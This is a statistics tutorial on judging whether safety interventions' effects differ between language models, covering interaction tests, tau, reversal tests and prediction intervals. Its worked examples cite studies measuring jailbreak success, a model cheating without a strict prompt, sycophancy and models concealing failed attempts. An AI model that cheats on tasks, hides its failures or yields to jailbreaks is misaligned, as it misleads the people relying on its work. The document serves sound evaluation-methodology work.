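Claiming that two effects agree requires an interval for their difference that is narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters. Equivalence tests check for this. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models' choices changed between gain and loss wording. It labeled each result "swayed", "within threshold" or "inconclusive", so uncertain results did not count as agreement. For GPT-4.1, a gap of 4.2 points with an interval from 0.3 to 9.4 was within the threshold, but a gap of 5.8 points with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6 was inconclusive. Comparisons between models could use the same three labels.

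### "It worked in one model but not in the other"

Researchers also make the opposite mistake of reporting a difference between models that the data do not support. In version A, the effects in Model 4 (9 points, p = 0.02) and Model 2 (6 points, p = 0.13) differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of 5.7. A difference at least that large would occur about 60% of the time if the true effects were equal. A team might still report that the instruction works in Model 4 but fails in Model 2, because only the effect in Model 4 is significant.

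Gelman and Stern made this point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). In their example, one effect is 25 with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012) and another is 10 with the same standard error (p = 0.32). The difference is 15, with a standard error of 14 (p = 0.29). In *Banishing "Black/White Thinking"*, Born (2019) describes presenting these numbers to neuroscience students as the results of two drugs. Before he shows them the direct comparison, the vast majority usually vote that the first drug is significantly better. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) notes that p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, so two identical experiments could easily produce them.

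Published research contains many such errors. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers had reason to compare two effects. The researchers tested the difference directly in 78 of these, but in the other 79 they at least once took one effect being significant and the other not as evidence that the effects differed. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues thought the mistake could have had serious consequences in about two thirds of those 79 articles.

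In Fukui's experiment with simulated groups of agents, the benefit of the safety instructions in English was significant in GPT-4o-mini but not in the Qwen model. This does not show that the instructions worked in one model and not in the other, because the 95% interval for the Qwen model includes a benefit as large as the one in GPT-4o-mini. Similarly, a clear change in Llama and unclear changes in two other models are not enough to establish Fukui's claim that the harm in Japanese is specific to Llama.

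The mistake can also affect comparisons between versions of an intervention. *PRISM* (2026) edited the activations of tool-using models and tested two methods of estimating which direction to edit. In Ministral, one method clearly reduced unsafe actions, while the confidence interval for the other's effect reached zero. But the interval for the difference between the methods also included zero, so the results don't show that one works better.

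Counting the models in which an effect is significant has the same weakness. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, yet together the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. An intervention could likewise help in every model but have a significant effect in only a few.

### Comparing the effects directly

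A team that wants to know whether two effects differ should calculate the difference and its confidence interval. A regression can make the same comparison. It predicts whether each response is unsafe using which model produced it, whether the intervention was active, and the combination of the two, called the model-by-intervention interaction. The interaction's coefficient estimates how much the intervention's effect differs between the models.

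The type of regression determines the unit of this comparison. A linear regression compares effects in percentage points, while a logistic regression, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes, compares changes in odds. Suppose the intervention cuts unsafe responses from 50% to 40% in one model and from 10% to 5% in another. The first model has the larger effect in percentage points, 10 against 5, but the second has the larger effect in odds, which fall by more than half, compared with a third in the first. Because an interaction in one unit may be absent or reversed in the other, the team should choose the unit before it sees the results.

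Giving every model the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise. If the team happens to draw prompts that exaggerate the effect in both models, much of the exaggeration cancels when it subtracts one effect from the other. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models' scores that also works for effects:

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

Here r is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two effects. With separate prompts, r is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If the models in version A shared their prompts and r were 0.5, the standard error of the difference between Models 2 and 3 would fall from 5.7 to 4 points. Before any correction for choosing the most extreme pair, the 95% interval for the difference would then run from 1.2 to 16.8, which excludes zero.

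When both arms also use the same prompts, the team can do this without the formula. For each prompt, it subtracts one model's change from the other's, then calculates the average of these differences and its standard error. The gain in precision depends on whether the intervention tends to help both models on the same prompts. If it helps them on different prompts, r can be negative, and sharing prompts then makes the standard error larger.

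The intervals around the separate effects contain no information about r, so Cumming's rules don't apply when models share prompts. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), which tested vision-language models on the same items under several conditions, used overlap only as a rough screen and reported paired tests where a comparison mattered.

A direct comparison is reliable only if its standard errors are accurate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the example with 800 prompts per arm, the real standard errors would be roughly twice as large, and the difference between 6 and 15 points would no longer be significant. *A Calibrated Instrument* also compares two samples from the same model, a check that could expose this problem.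 There is no true difference between the samples, so a method that often detects one is underestimating the noise.

### Agreement among tested models says little about the next one

Even if a team does all of this well and shows that the effects in three models are equal to within 1 point, a fourth model could still respond quite differently.

*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) illustrates how much an effect can differ between models. It compared how often eight models claimed protective abilities they did not have under a monologue framing and a dialogue framing. The dialogue framing raised the rate in all eight, by 14 points in the Qwen model, 22 in Llama and 28 in GPT. A team that had tested only those three might have expected a rise of about 20 points in the next model. In the other five, the rise ranged from 50 points in Gemma to 87 in Claude.

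Those three models had the smallest increases, and they are one of 56 possible sets of three, so a random choice would rarely have been this misleading. But researchers seldom choose models at random. They often pick ones that are cheap to run or already installed, and they could not have told from these three results that the other five models had larger increases.

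## Measuring how much effects differ between models

Twenty models allow 190 pairwise comparisons, so a team that tests many models needs a single measure of how much the effects differ. Meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to combine several trials of one treatment, provides such measures, and its methods also work when each model takes the place of a trial. The inputs are each model's estimated effect and its standard error, and a mistake in either can create false differences or hide real ones.

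### Points or ratios

Suppose an intervention halves the rate of unsafe behavior in four models that initially act unsafely on 40%, 20%, 10% and 4% of prompts. The effect is the same in all four when measured as a ratio, but in percentage points the reductions are 20, 10, 5 and 2. Their standard deviation is about 8 points, nearly as large as their average of 9.

Ratios also depend on which outcome the team counts. Unsafe behavior halves in every model, but safe behavior rises by a third in the first model (from 60% to 80%) and by only 2% in the last (from 96% to 98%). *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, reports that ratios are on average more consistent across trials than differences in percentage points. Some statisticians dispute this because they expect tests to detect variation more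 often when effects are measured in points. The chapter also reports that, for treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome, ratios of the bad outcome are more consistent than ratios of its absence.

The handbook generally recommends analyzing ratios and then converting the result to percentage points for readers. A developer whose model acts unsafely on 12% of prompts can then read "halves the rate" as a drop of 6 percentage points. Deeks and colleagues advise against choosing whichever scale makes the results look most consistent, since this can make the average seem more precise than it is.

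A ratio is undefined when the rate without the intervention is zero. DeepSeek-R1 never cheated, even without the strict prompt of Kouremetis and colleagues, so it provides no information about the ratio. Its effect in percentage points is zero, which makes the prompt look like a failure even though there was no cheating to prevent. The four-model example avoids these problems because all its rates are near 50%, so the calculations below use percentage points.

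### What the standard error must cover

A standard error should account for every source of noise that would change the estimate if the team repeated the experiment on the same model. The simple formula accounts only for the random choice of independent prompts. If the team ignores the other sources, the standard error is too small, and the extra noise looks like a difference between models.

Prompts are often not independent, because test designers build many of them from a few templates. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used a public set of 1,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals. The set combines 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, so about 13 prompts share each template. If m prompts share a template and their results have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor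 of

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 13 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8. In version A of the example, it would raise the standard error from 4 points to more than 7.

Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Models usually answer with some randomness, so teams often collect several responses to each prompt. Twenty responses to each of 310 prompts make 6,200 responses, and the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.9 points. But if the model nearly always behaves the same way on a given prompt, the extra responses add almost no information and the true standard error is still about 4. The team should average the responses to each prompt, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

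Many teams use an AI model to judge whether each response is unsafe, and the judge's errors can also make effects look different between models. If the judge catches a share a of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share b of the safe ones, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (a − b). Suppose the true effect is 12 points in two models, but the judge is more accurate on one model's style of response, so that a − b is 0.9 for that model and 0.6 for the other. The measured effects would then be 10.8 and 7.2 points. Testing more prompts would make this false difference more statistically significant.

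Consistent answers from a judge don't rule out such errors. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three AI judges on humor, helpfulness and summaries. In comparisons of humorous texts, listing a text first lowered one judge's preference for it (Jev, by 2.3 points of probability) and raised another's (Perplexity Decider, by 4.6 points). Repeating the same request would not have revealed Perplexity Decider's bias, because it changed its choice in at most 0.08% of cases. A team therefore needs human labels for a sample of responses from every model, with and without the intervention.

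### Variation between training runs

Interventions that involve training have another source of noise. Training the same model twice on the same data with the same settings can produce different results because of random choices such as the order of the examples.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how much a behavior that matters for safety varied when they trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle. Before this training, the model already tended to admit when its attempt had failed, and the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 runs ended with similar ability, solving between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

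The starting model admitted 68% of its failures. Training lowered this rate by 5 points on average, but ten runs ended above the starting rate and ten below. A team with only one run could have reported that training raised the rate by 23 points or lowered it by 42, and more test prompts would not have corrected the mistake. The standard deviation between runs was about 19 points, so a team would need about 22 runs to estimate the average effect in this one model with a standard error of 4 points.

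Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and data order fixed and changed only how the computer grouped the calculations, which slightly affects rounding. Across six configurations, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating one configuration exactly gave identical results each time, so an exact rerun can't show how much a method's results vary.

Some behaviors are more stable. Feng and colleagues also trained the model to use a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined when to use it, its frequency after further training ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models also did not show the large spread in admitting failure. These results suggest that run-to-run variation is largest for behaviors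 that the training affects but doesn't directly control, and that a team can't assume one model's variation applies to another.

Methods that train safety directly have given steadier results. *DACE* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each of two safety methods. On one set of jailbreaks, average attack success differed by 12.8 points between the methods, while the standard deviations between runs were 1.6 and 0.7 points. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) also used three runs per method, in Qwen3-1.7B. It reduced a measure of the model's dependence on the prompt template from 23.8 to 11.9, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 1.0. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times it. But both improvements are large enough to be convincing in the model tested.

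Outside safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with new seeds and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance. Counting both would make the standard error about 1.7 times the standard error from sampling alone.

The original model is also the product of one training run. Chang and colleagues studied 150 models, made from 25 sets of pretraining data with three pretraining runs per set and two separate runs of the same safety training on each pretrained model. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the interval for pretraining data is 12% to 70%), and they describe vulnerability rather than the effect of an intervention. But about half of the variation came from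 chance differences between runs of the same procedure, so a difference between one Qwen model and one Llama model may not reflect how the two developers build their models.

Most studies across models train each model only once, usually because of cost. *SHARD* (2026) tested a safety method in seven models, and retraining each of them several times was too expensive. Instead, it repeatedly sampled responses from the models already trained and found little variation. It acknowledged that repeated sampling does not replace retraining.

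With one run per model, the variance of the estimated effects is roughly

variance between models + variance between runs + sampling variance.

The team can calculate the last term but can't separate the first two. If the intervention in version B were a training method whose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 points, chance alone could produce effects as different as 6 and 15 in four models that respond identically on average. The combined spread is still useful to someone who plans to train a new model once, because they face both kinds of variation. But it can't justify telling developers that the method suits Model 3 better than Model 2. To support that claim, the team needs at least two runs in several of the models.

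Even a very small p-value for an effect in one model doesn't show that the effect will appear in another, because it describes only the result for the model tested. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) studied a model that plans movements in a simulated pair of rooms. In one trained version, a test planned in advance found a 39.1-point advantage for goals in the same room (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸). In another trained version, the difference was −6.4 points.

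### Q, I-squared and tau

Once a team has sound standard errors, it can separate real differences from noise. van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q‐statistic*, set out the usual model, in which each estimated effect is the sum of three parts:

Yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the estimated effect in model i, μ is the average true effect across models, uᵢ is model i's true effect minus μ, and eᵢ is the sampling error. Heterogeneity means the uᵢ are not all zero. Three statistics describe it in different ways.

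Cochran's Q measures whether the estimated effects differ by more than sampling error would explain:

Q = Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)² / sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the standard error for model i, and Ȳ is an average that gives more weight to precise estimates. If the true effects are equal across all k models, Q averages k − 1 and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which can be used to compute a p-value.

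I-squared estimates the share of the variation in the estimated effects that is real:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative.

Tau (τ) is the between-model standard deviation, the typical distance of a model's true effect from the average. When all models have the same standard error s, the usual estimate is

τ² = (variance of the estimated effects) − s², or zero if this is negative.

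Tau is measured in the same units as the effect. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of models have a true effect within one tau of the average, and about 95% have one within two.

In version A, the effects are 12, 6, 15 and 9 points, with an average of 10.5. Their differences from the average are 1.5, −4.5, 4.5 and −1.5, and the squares add up to 45. Each standard error is 4 points, so Q = 45/16 = 2.81. With 3 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.42. Because Q is less than the degrees of freedom, I-squared is zero. The variance of the four effects is 45/3 = 15, which is less than the squared standard error of 16, so the estimate of tau is also zero.

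A team might conclude from these numbers that the instruction works equally well in all four models. The confidence interval for tau shows how little the data support this. The Q-profile method finds the interval by trying different values of tau and recalculating Q with τ² added to each squared standard error:

Q(τ²) = Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

The weights in Ȳ change in the same way. The 95% interval contains every tau for which Q(τ²) is between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution, which are 0.22 and 9.35 for four models. In version A, Q(τ²) is 2.81 when tau is zero, which is within this range, so the interval starts at zero. Q(τ²) falls as tau rises and reaches 0.22 when tau is about 13.9 points, so the interval ends there.

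The interval for tau therefore runs from 0 to 13.9 points. With an average effect of 10.5 points, a tau of 13.9 would mean that the instruction makes more than a fifth of models less safe. The data are consistent with that, and also with the instruction having the same effect in every model.

Q rarely detects differences in a study this small. If the true tau were 4 points, the test would be significant only about 27% of the time. With 5,000 prompts per arm, that would rise to about 93%.

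Larger collections of studies can also leave tau very uncertain. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 14 studies that compared how quickly people with and without eating disorders complete a task. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, and tau was estimated at 0.15, with an interval from 0 to 0.49. Reporting only "no evidence of heterogeneity" (p = 0.21) would have hidden the possibility that tau was larger than the average effect.

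According to *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, simulations by Viechtbauer found the Q-profile interval among the most accurate methods, even with few studies. But van Aert and colleagues found that a 95% interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time when individual studies are small. Testing each model on thousands of prompts reduces that problem, but it doesn't help if the true effects fall into separate groups, because a single tau would describe neither group well. Effects split this way when consistency training increased sycophancy in base versions of Llama 3.1 but not in instruction-tuned ones.

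### Why tau is the number to report

Version B has the same four effects, but each standard error is 1 point. Q is therefore 45, I-squared is 93%, and the estimate of tau is √(15 − 1), or about 3.7 points. The table also includes the version with 800 prompts per arm.

| Prompts per arm | Standard error (points) | Q | p | I-squared | Estimated tau (points) | 95% interval for tau (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
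| 310 (version A) | 4 | 2.8 | 0.42 | 0% | 0 | 0 to 13.9 |
| 800 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 0.07 | 58% | 3.0 | 0 to 14.2 |
| 5,000 (version B) | 1 | 45 | under 0.001 | 93% | 3.7 | 2.0 to 14.4 |

I-squared rises from 0% to 93% although the estimated effects are identical. With more prompts, sampling error explains less of the variation, so a larger share must come from real differences between models. With an average effect of 10.5 points and a tau of 3.7, about two thirds of models would gain between 7 and 14 points, so the instruction works more evenly than a reader might conclude from the 93% alone.

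I-squared measures the share of the observed variation in effects that is real, not the size of that variation. *Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an intervention whose average effect is 50 points. If I-squared is 50%, the effects in different populations could range from 40 to 60 or from 10 to 90, and a reader can't tell which from I-squared.

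I-squared can misrank interventions by how much their effects vary between models. Suppose a team tests one intervention, with a tau of 4 points, on 310 prompts per arm and another, with a tau of 1 point, on 80,000 prompts per arm. If rates are near 50%, the expected I-squared is about 50% for the first and 94% for the second, although the first intervention's effect varies four times as much.

Higgins, who helped introduce the I-squared index, and López-López give the same warning in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (2025). Researchers often call values of 25%, 50% and 75% low, moderate and high, but Higgins and his colleagues proposed those labels only for randomized trials. In 134 meta-analyses of how common a condition is, a field with many very large surveys, the median I-squared was 96.9%. AI evaluations with thousands of prompts resemble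 those surveys more than small trials, so we should expect a high I-squared even when models differ little.

The value also depends on how it is calculated when standard errors are unequal. Higgins and López-López used different definitions on 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis and obtained values from 47% to 94%. *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative for odds ratios that does not depend on sample size. But its result is a proportion, so a developer who wants to know how many points an effect might vary by still needs tau.

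Higgins and López-López recommend tau for describing the actual amount of heterogeneity, but *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of the meta-analyses reported tau or its square.

Tau should be reported with its confidence interval even when a study uses many prompts. In version B, the interval runs from 2.0 to 14.4 points, so the effects clearly differ between models, but the size of the variation is very uncertain. Using sixteen times as many prompts ruled out a tau of zero but did not lower the upper limit. Even with unlimited prompts, the interval would run from 2.2 to 14.4 points, because the study has only four models.

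For effects measured as ratios, Chatfield and colleagues recommend reporting exp(τ), the factor by which true ratios typically vary around their average. In the BCG trials, the vaccine roughly halved the risk of tuberculosis on average, and exp(τ) was 1.75. If the average ratio is 0.5, about two thirds of true ratios lie between 0.5/1.75 and 0.5 × 1.75, or 0.29 and 0.88. About 95% lie between 0.16 and 1.53, and a ratio above 1 means the vaccine raised the risk.

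### When an effect changes direction

Gail and Simon (1985), in *Testing for Qualitative Interactions between Treatment Effects and Patient Subsets*, distinguish two ways a treatment's effect can vary between groups of patients. In a quantitative interaction, the treatment helps every group but by different amounts, while in a qualitative interaction it helps some groups and harms others. They consider quantitative interactions usually less important for medical practice.

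The distinction matters for AI safety for the same reason. If an intervention raises a safety score by 6 points in one model and 15 in another, both developers have reason to use it, unless its drawbacks outweigh the gain. If it raises the score by 15 points in one model and lowers it by 6 in another, the second developer would make their model less safe by relying on the average. A reversal also appears whether the team measures effects in points, ratios or odds, whereas a difference in size can disappear when the team changes the scale.

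Neither Q nor tau can show whether an effect reversed. Suppose the estimated effect in Model 2 of version A were −6 points instead of 6. Q would rise to 16.3 (p = 0.001), which is strong evidence that the effects differ. But −6 is only 1.5 standard errors below zero, so the true effect in Model 2 could easily be a small benefit.

The Gail-Simon test checks for reversals, where an intervention helps some models and harms others. Following SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the team divides each effect by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for positive and negative effects. The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, so it is large only when there is clear evidence of both benefit and harm. For four models, it must exceed 5.43 to be significant at the 5% level.

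In the altered version A, the positive effects give a sum of 28.1 and the single negative effect gives only 2.25, so the reversal is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). With 800 prompts per arm, the smaller sum would be 5.76 and the reversal would be just significant (p = 0.04). In the original example, every effect is positive, so the smaller sum is zero.

*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (1993) presents the range test, an alternative to the Gail-Simon test that uses only the most positive and most negative results. With four models, it requires a benefit of at least 2.12 standard errors in one model and harm of at least 2.12 standard errors in another. It is well suited to finding one badly affected model among many that benefit, while the Gail-Simon test can combine weaker evidence of harm from several models.

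The evidence for a reversal can vary greatly, even among the safety prompts discussed earlier. The prompt that Nawal and colleagues tested had opposite effects in two models, about 14 points in a Llama model and 15 points in a Qwen model. For two models, the Gail-Simon test requires each effect to be at least 1.64 standard errors from zero. With effects this large, about 45 independent prompts per arm would be enough.

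The evidence is much weaker for Zong and colleagues' prompt, which raised attack success in six of 13 models. Even if all six increases had matched the largest, 5.3 points, the test would give a p-value of about 0.21 with standard errors of 4.4 points. These results don't show whether the prompt made some models less safe while helping others.

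## Predicting the effect in a model that was not tested

A developer who wants to add the safety instruction to a fifth model needs to know how it will affect that model. In version B of the example, the instruction clearly helped all four tested models, by 6 to 15 points. Depending on the analysis, those four results give an interval as narrow as 9.5 to 11.5 points or as wide as −3 to 24. Both calculations are correct, but only the wide interval is a prediction of the effect in the fifth model.

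### Three ways to treat differences between models

As before, each observed effect is the sum of an average effect, the model's deviation from that average, and sampling error. The analyses differ in their assumptions about the deviations.

A common-effect analysis assumes that the instruction has the same effect in every model, so the estimates differ only because of sampling error. Averaging four estimates with standard errors of 1 point gives a standard error of 1/√4, or 0.5, and an interval from 9.5 to 11.5 points. If the assumption were true, this interval would apply to any model. In version B the assumption is clearly false, so the interval describes only the average effect in these four models. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, advise medical and social researchers to avoid common-effect analyses because the intervals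 do not allow for differences between true effects. They think a common effect is plausible mainly when a treatment does nothing in any study.

A team can also treat the model as a fixed category and estimate a separate effect for each model. This requires no assumption about how the effects are related, so it provides no information about a model that was not tested. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used this approach to check a well-known claim that language models lack genuine reasoning. The claim came from a study in which 25 models did worse on school math problems when the names and numbers changed. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of them, analyzed each separately and found a significant change in only eight. The other twelve may still have got slightly worse, but the results support the paper's argument that different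 models fail in different ways and that blanket claims about language models are premature.

A random-effects analysis assumes that the deviations come from a shared distribution, usually normal with mean zero and standard deviation tau. It can predict the effect in the fifth model because it assumes that model's deviation comes from the same distribution. The analysis can support a claim about the average effect over models of this kind or about the effect in the next model, but the two claims need different intervals.

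### The fallacy applied to models

Researchers who test a few words and draw a conclusion about words in general commit what Clark called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The error comes from leaving out the deviations of individual words. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman had raised the problem before Clark. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* quotes his remark that many studies "have little scientific point" if their conclusions cover only the words they used. Clark proposed test statistics that allow for variation between words as well as between people. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulations in which tests that allowed for only one of these kinds of variation produced false positives, in extreme cases, at ten or more times the intended rate.

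The error can be just as large with AI models. Suppose an instruction has an average effect of zero over a population of models and tau is 4 points, so it helps half of the models and harms the other half. A team tests four of them with 5,000 prompts per arm. The average of the four estimates will typically be about 2 points from zero, but its standard error in a common-effect analysis will be only 0.5. The team will then find a significant average effect about 63% of the time instead of 5%. Adding prompts makes this worse, because the calculated standard error shrinks while the differences between models stay the same.

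In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that much of psychology has this problem. Researchers routinely allow for variation between participants, but few do the same for other things they clearly want to generalize over, such as stimuli, tasks and research sites. Their conclusions are then far broader than their statistics can support.

### A random intercept is not enough

Researchers who analyze individual responses often use a mixed-effects regression, which combines average effects with random deviations. For a safety intervention, a simple version is

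unsafe rate in model i = (a + aᵢ) − (μ + uᵢ)x

where x is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it. The average baseline rate is a, and the average effect is μ. The term aᵢ, called a random intercept, lets each model have its own baseline. The term uᵢ, called a random slope, lets each model have its own effect.

A random intercept alone provides almost no support for a claim that the effect generalizes, because the regression compares the two arms within each model and differences in baseline cancel out. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared models across categories of questions and likewise found that a random intercept for category contributed little to the standard error of the comparison. In version B, a regression with only a random intercept for model would give nearly the same interval as the common-effect analysis, 9.5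 to 11.5 points. The team could truthfully report treating model as a random effect, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the interval applies to new models.

In the notation of common statistical software, "(1 | model)" adds only a random intercept for each model, while "(1 + intervention | model)" also adds a random slope for the intervention. A reader checking whether an analysis supports a claim about other models should look for the second form. It also matters whether the random effects are for models or for something else. In its main analysis of 72,000 answers, *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* used random intercepts for conversations and reported an odds ratio of 2.57, with an interval from 2.48 to 2.66. That narrow interval applies to more conversations with the same six models, not to a seventh model.

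Some recent studies do include slopes. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests models in many languages, lets the effect of model size differ between model families and warns that confidence intervals would otherwise be too narrow. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) lets the effect of the number of tokens a model needs per word differ between seven models.

Others try to include slopes but drop them when the regression does not fit properly. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, fitted two regressions with model-specific effects. Both produced singular fits, in which the software typically estimates that some of the variation is exactly zero, so the study reported a version with only a random intercept. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) started with the fullest set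 of random effects and removed slopes until the software could fit the regression, which left only intercepts. Both studies disclosed this, and simplifying a regression that will not fit is common practice. But a singular fit often means that there are too few models to estimate how much the effect varies between them, and removing the slope then assumes that it does not vary.

A team can avoid this problem by first estimating the effect and standard error in each model, then combining the estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis. The deviations in the meta-analysis are the random slopes. Tau can still be estimated as zero, but it appears in the results, so readers can ask for its confidence interval.

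### The average effect and the effect in the next model

The interval for the average should depend on how much the estimated effects differ. In version B, their variance is 15, so the standard error of their average is √(15/4), or 1.94 points. The conventional method multiplies this by 1.96 and gives an interval from 6.7 to 14.3 points.

This interval is too narrow for four models because it treats tau as known. The Hartung-Knapp method replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few results. Four models give three degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.18, so the interval runs from 4.3 to 16.7 points. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (van Aert and Jackson, 2019) shows that the method is equivalent to a weighted regression with only an intercept.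 When all the standard errors are equal, the method gives the ordinary confidence interval for an average, treating each model's effect as one observation.

*The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) found that this method considerably outperforms the conventional one, which often produces the wrong rate of false positives. The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns that the conventional method's intervals can be deceptively narrow with fewer than about ten studies.

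The Hartung-Knapp method can give too narrow an interval when a few estimates happen to be close together. If the effects in version A were 10, 11, 10 and 11 points, each with a standard error of 4, the interval would run from 9.6 to 11.4 points, which is far too narrow for data this noisy. In *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015) examine a modification that prevents this by not letting the standard error fall below the conventional one. The interval then becomes 4.1 to 16.9 points. In *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017) recommend reporting results from more conventional methods alongside the Hartung-Knapp results as a check.

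Even a good interval for the average effect doesn't show what the effect will be in a particular model. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this by comparing eight trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which showed no sign of real differences in effect, with 80 invented studies whose effects varied widely. Both sets had exactly the same average, and the same standard error because the larger number of invented studies offset their greater variation. The two intervals for the average were therefore identical, although only the invented treatment would help some groups and harm others.

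For the next model, the relevant range is the prediction interval:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and t is the multiplier. In version B, τ² is 14 and SE² is 3.75, so the square root of their sum is 4.2 points. With three degrees of freedom, the interval runs from about −3 to 24 points. Higgins and colleagues, who proposed this type of interval, suggested two degrees of freedom for four studies, which gives −8 to 29. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls using the t-distribution an ad hoc modification, and neither choice of degrees of freedom is exact.

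| Calculation for version B | 95% interval (points) | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect analysis | 9.5 to 11.5 | The average effect in these four models |
| Random-effects average (Hartung-Knapp) | 4.3 to 16.7 | The average effect over models of this kind |
| Prediction interval | −3 to 24 | The effect in the next model of this kind |

The instruction helped all four models, and these results make harm to a fifth unlikely but don't rule it out. Under the assumptions behind the prediction interval, the chance of a negative effect in the next model is about 4%. If the average were known to be 10.5 points and tau to be 3.7, the chance would be about 0.25%, and 95% of models would gain between 3 and 18 points. The prediction interval is wider than this range mostly because the average and tau were estimated from only four models.

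Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, studied predictions for patients in hospitals that had contributed no data. A researcher does not know how far a new hospital deviates from the average, so the prediction has to use the average, and the variation between hospitals remains in the error however well the average is estimated. In one set of simulations, this variation and the variation between patients set a minimum error of 5. Spreading 200 patients over 40 hospitals instead of 5 lowered the error from 5.90 to 5.21. Testing the safety instruction on more models would likewise improve the estimates of the average and tau, but it would not make the models more alike. With 100 models and the same spread of effects as in version B, the interval for the average would shrink to 9.7 to 11.3 points, while the prediction interval would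 still run from 3 to 18.

A developer can improve the prediction by running even a small test on the new model. Suppose the test uses 310 prompts per arm and gives an effect of 2 points with a standard error of 4. On its own, this is too noisy to be useful. Combining it with the prediction from version B, and weighting each by its precision, gives an estimate of about 6 points with a standard error of about 3. This method, which statisticians call borrowing strength, is justified only if the new model resembles the models in the other studies.

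### When the estimate of tau is zero

Version A has the same four effects as version B but one sixteenth as many prompts, and its estimate of tau is zero. With tau at zero, the formula gives a prediction interval of 4.3 to 16.7 points, the same as the interval for the average. Using two degrees of freedom would widen it only to about 2 to 19 points.

Version A, which has the noisier data, therefore gives the more confident prediction. It seems to rule out harm in the next model, while version B does not. This makes no sense, and it happens because the formula treats the uncertain estimate of tau as exact. In version A, tau could be anything from 0 to 13.9 points, but the calculation used only 0.

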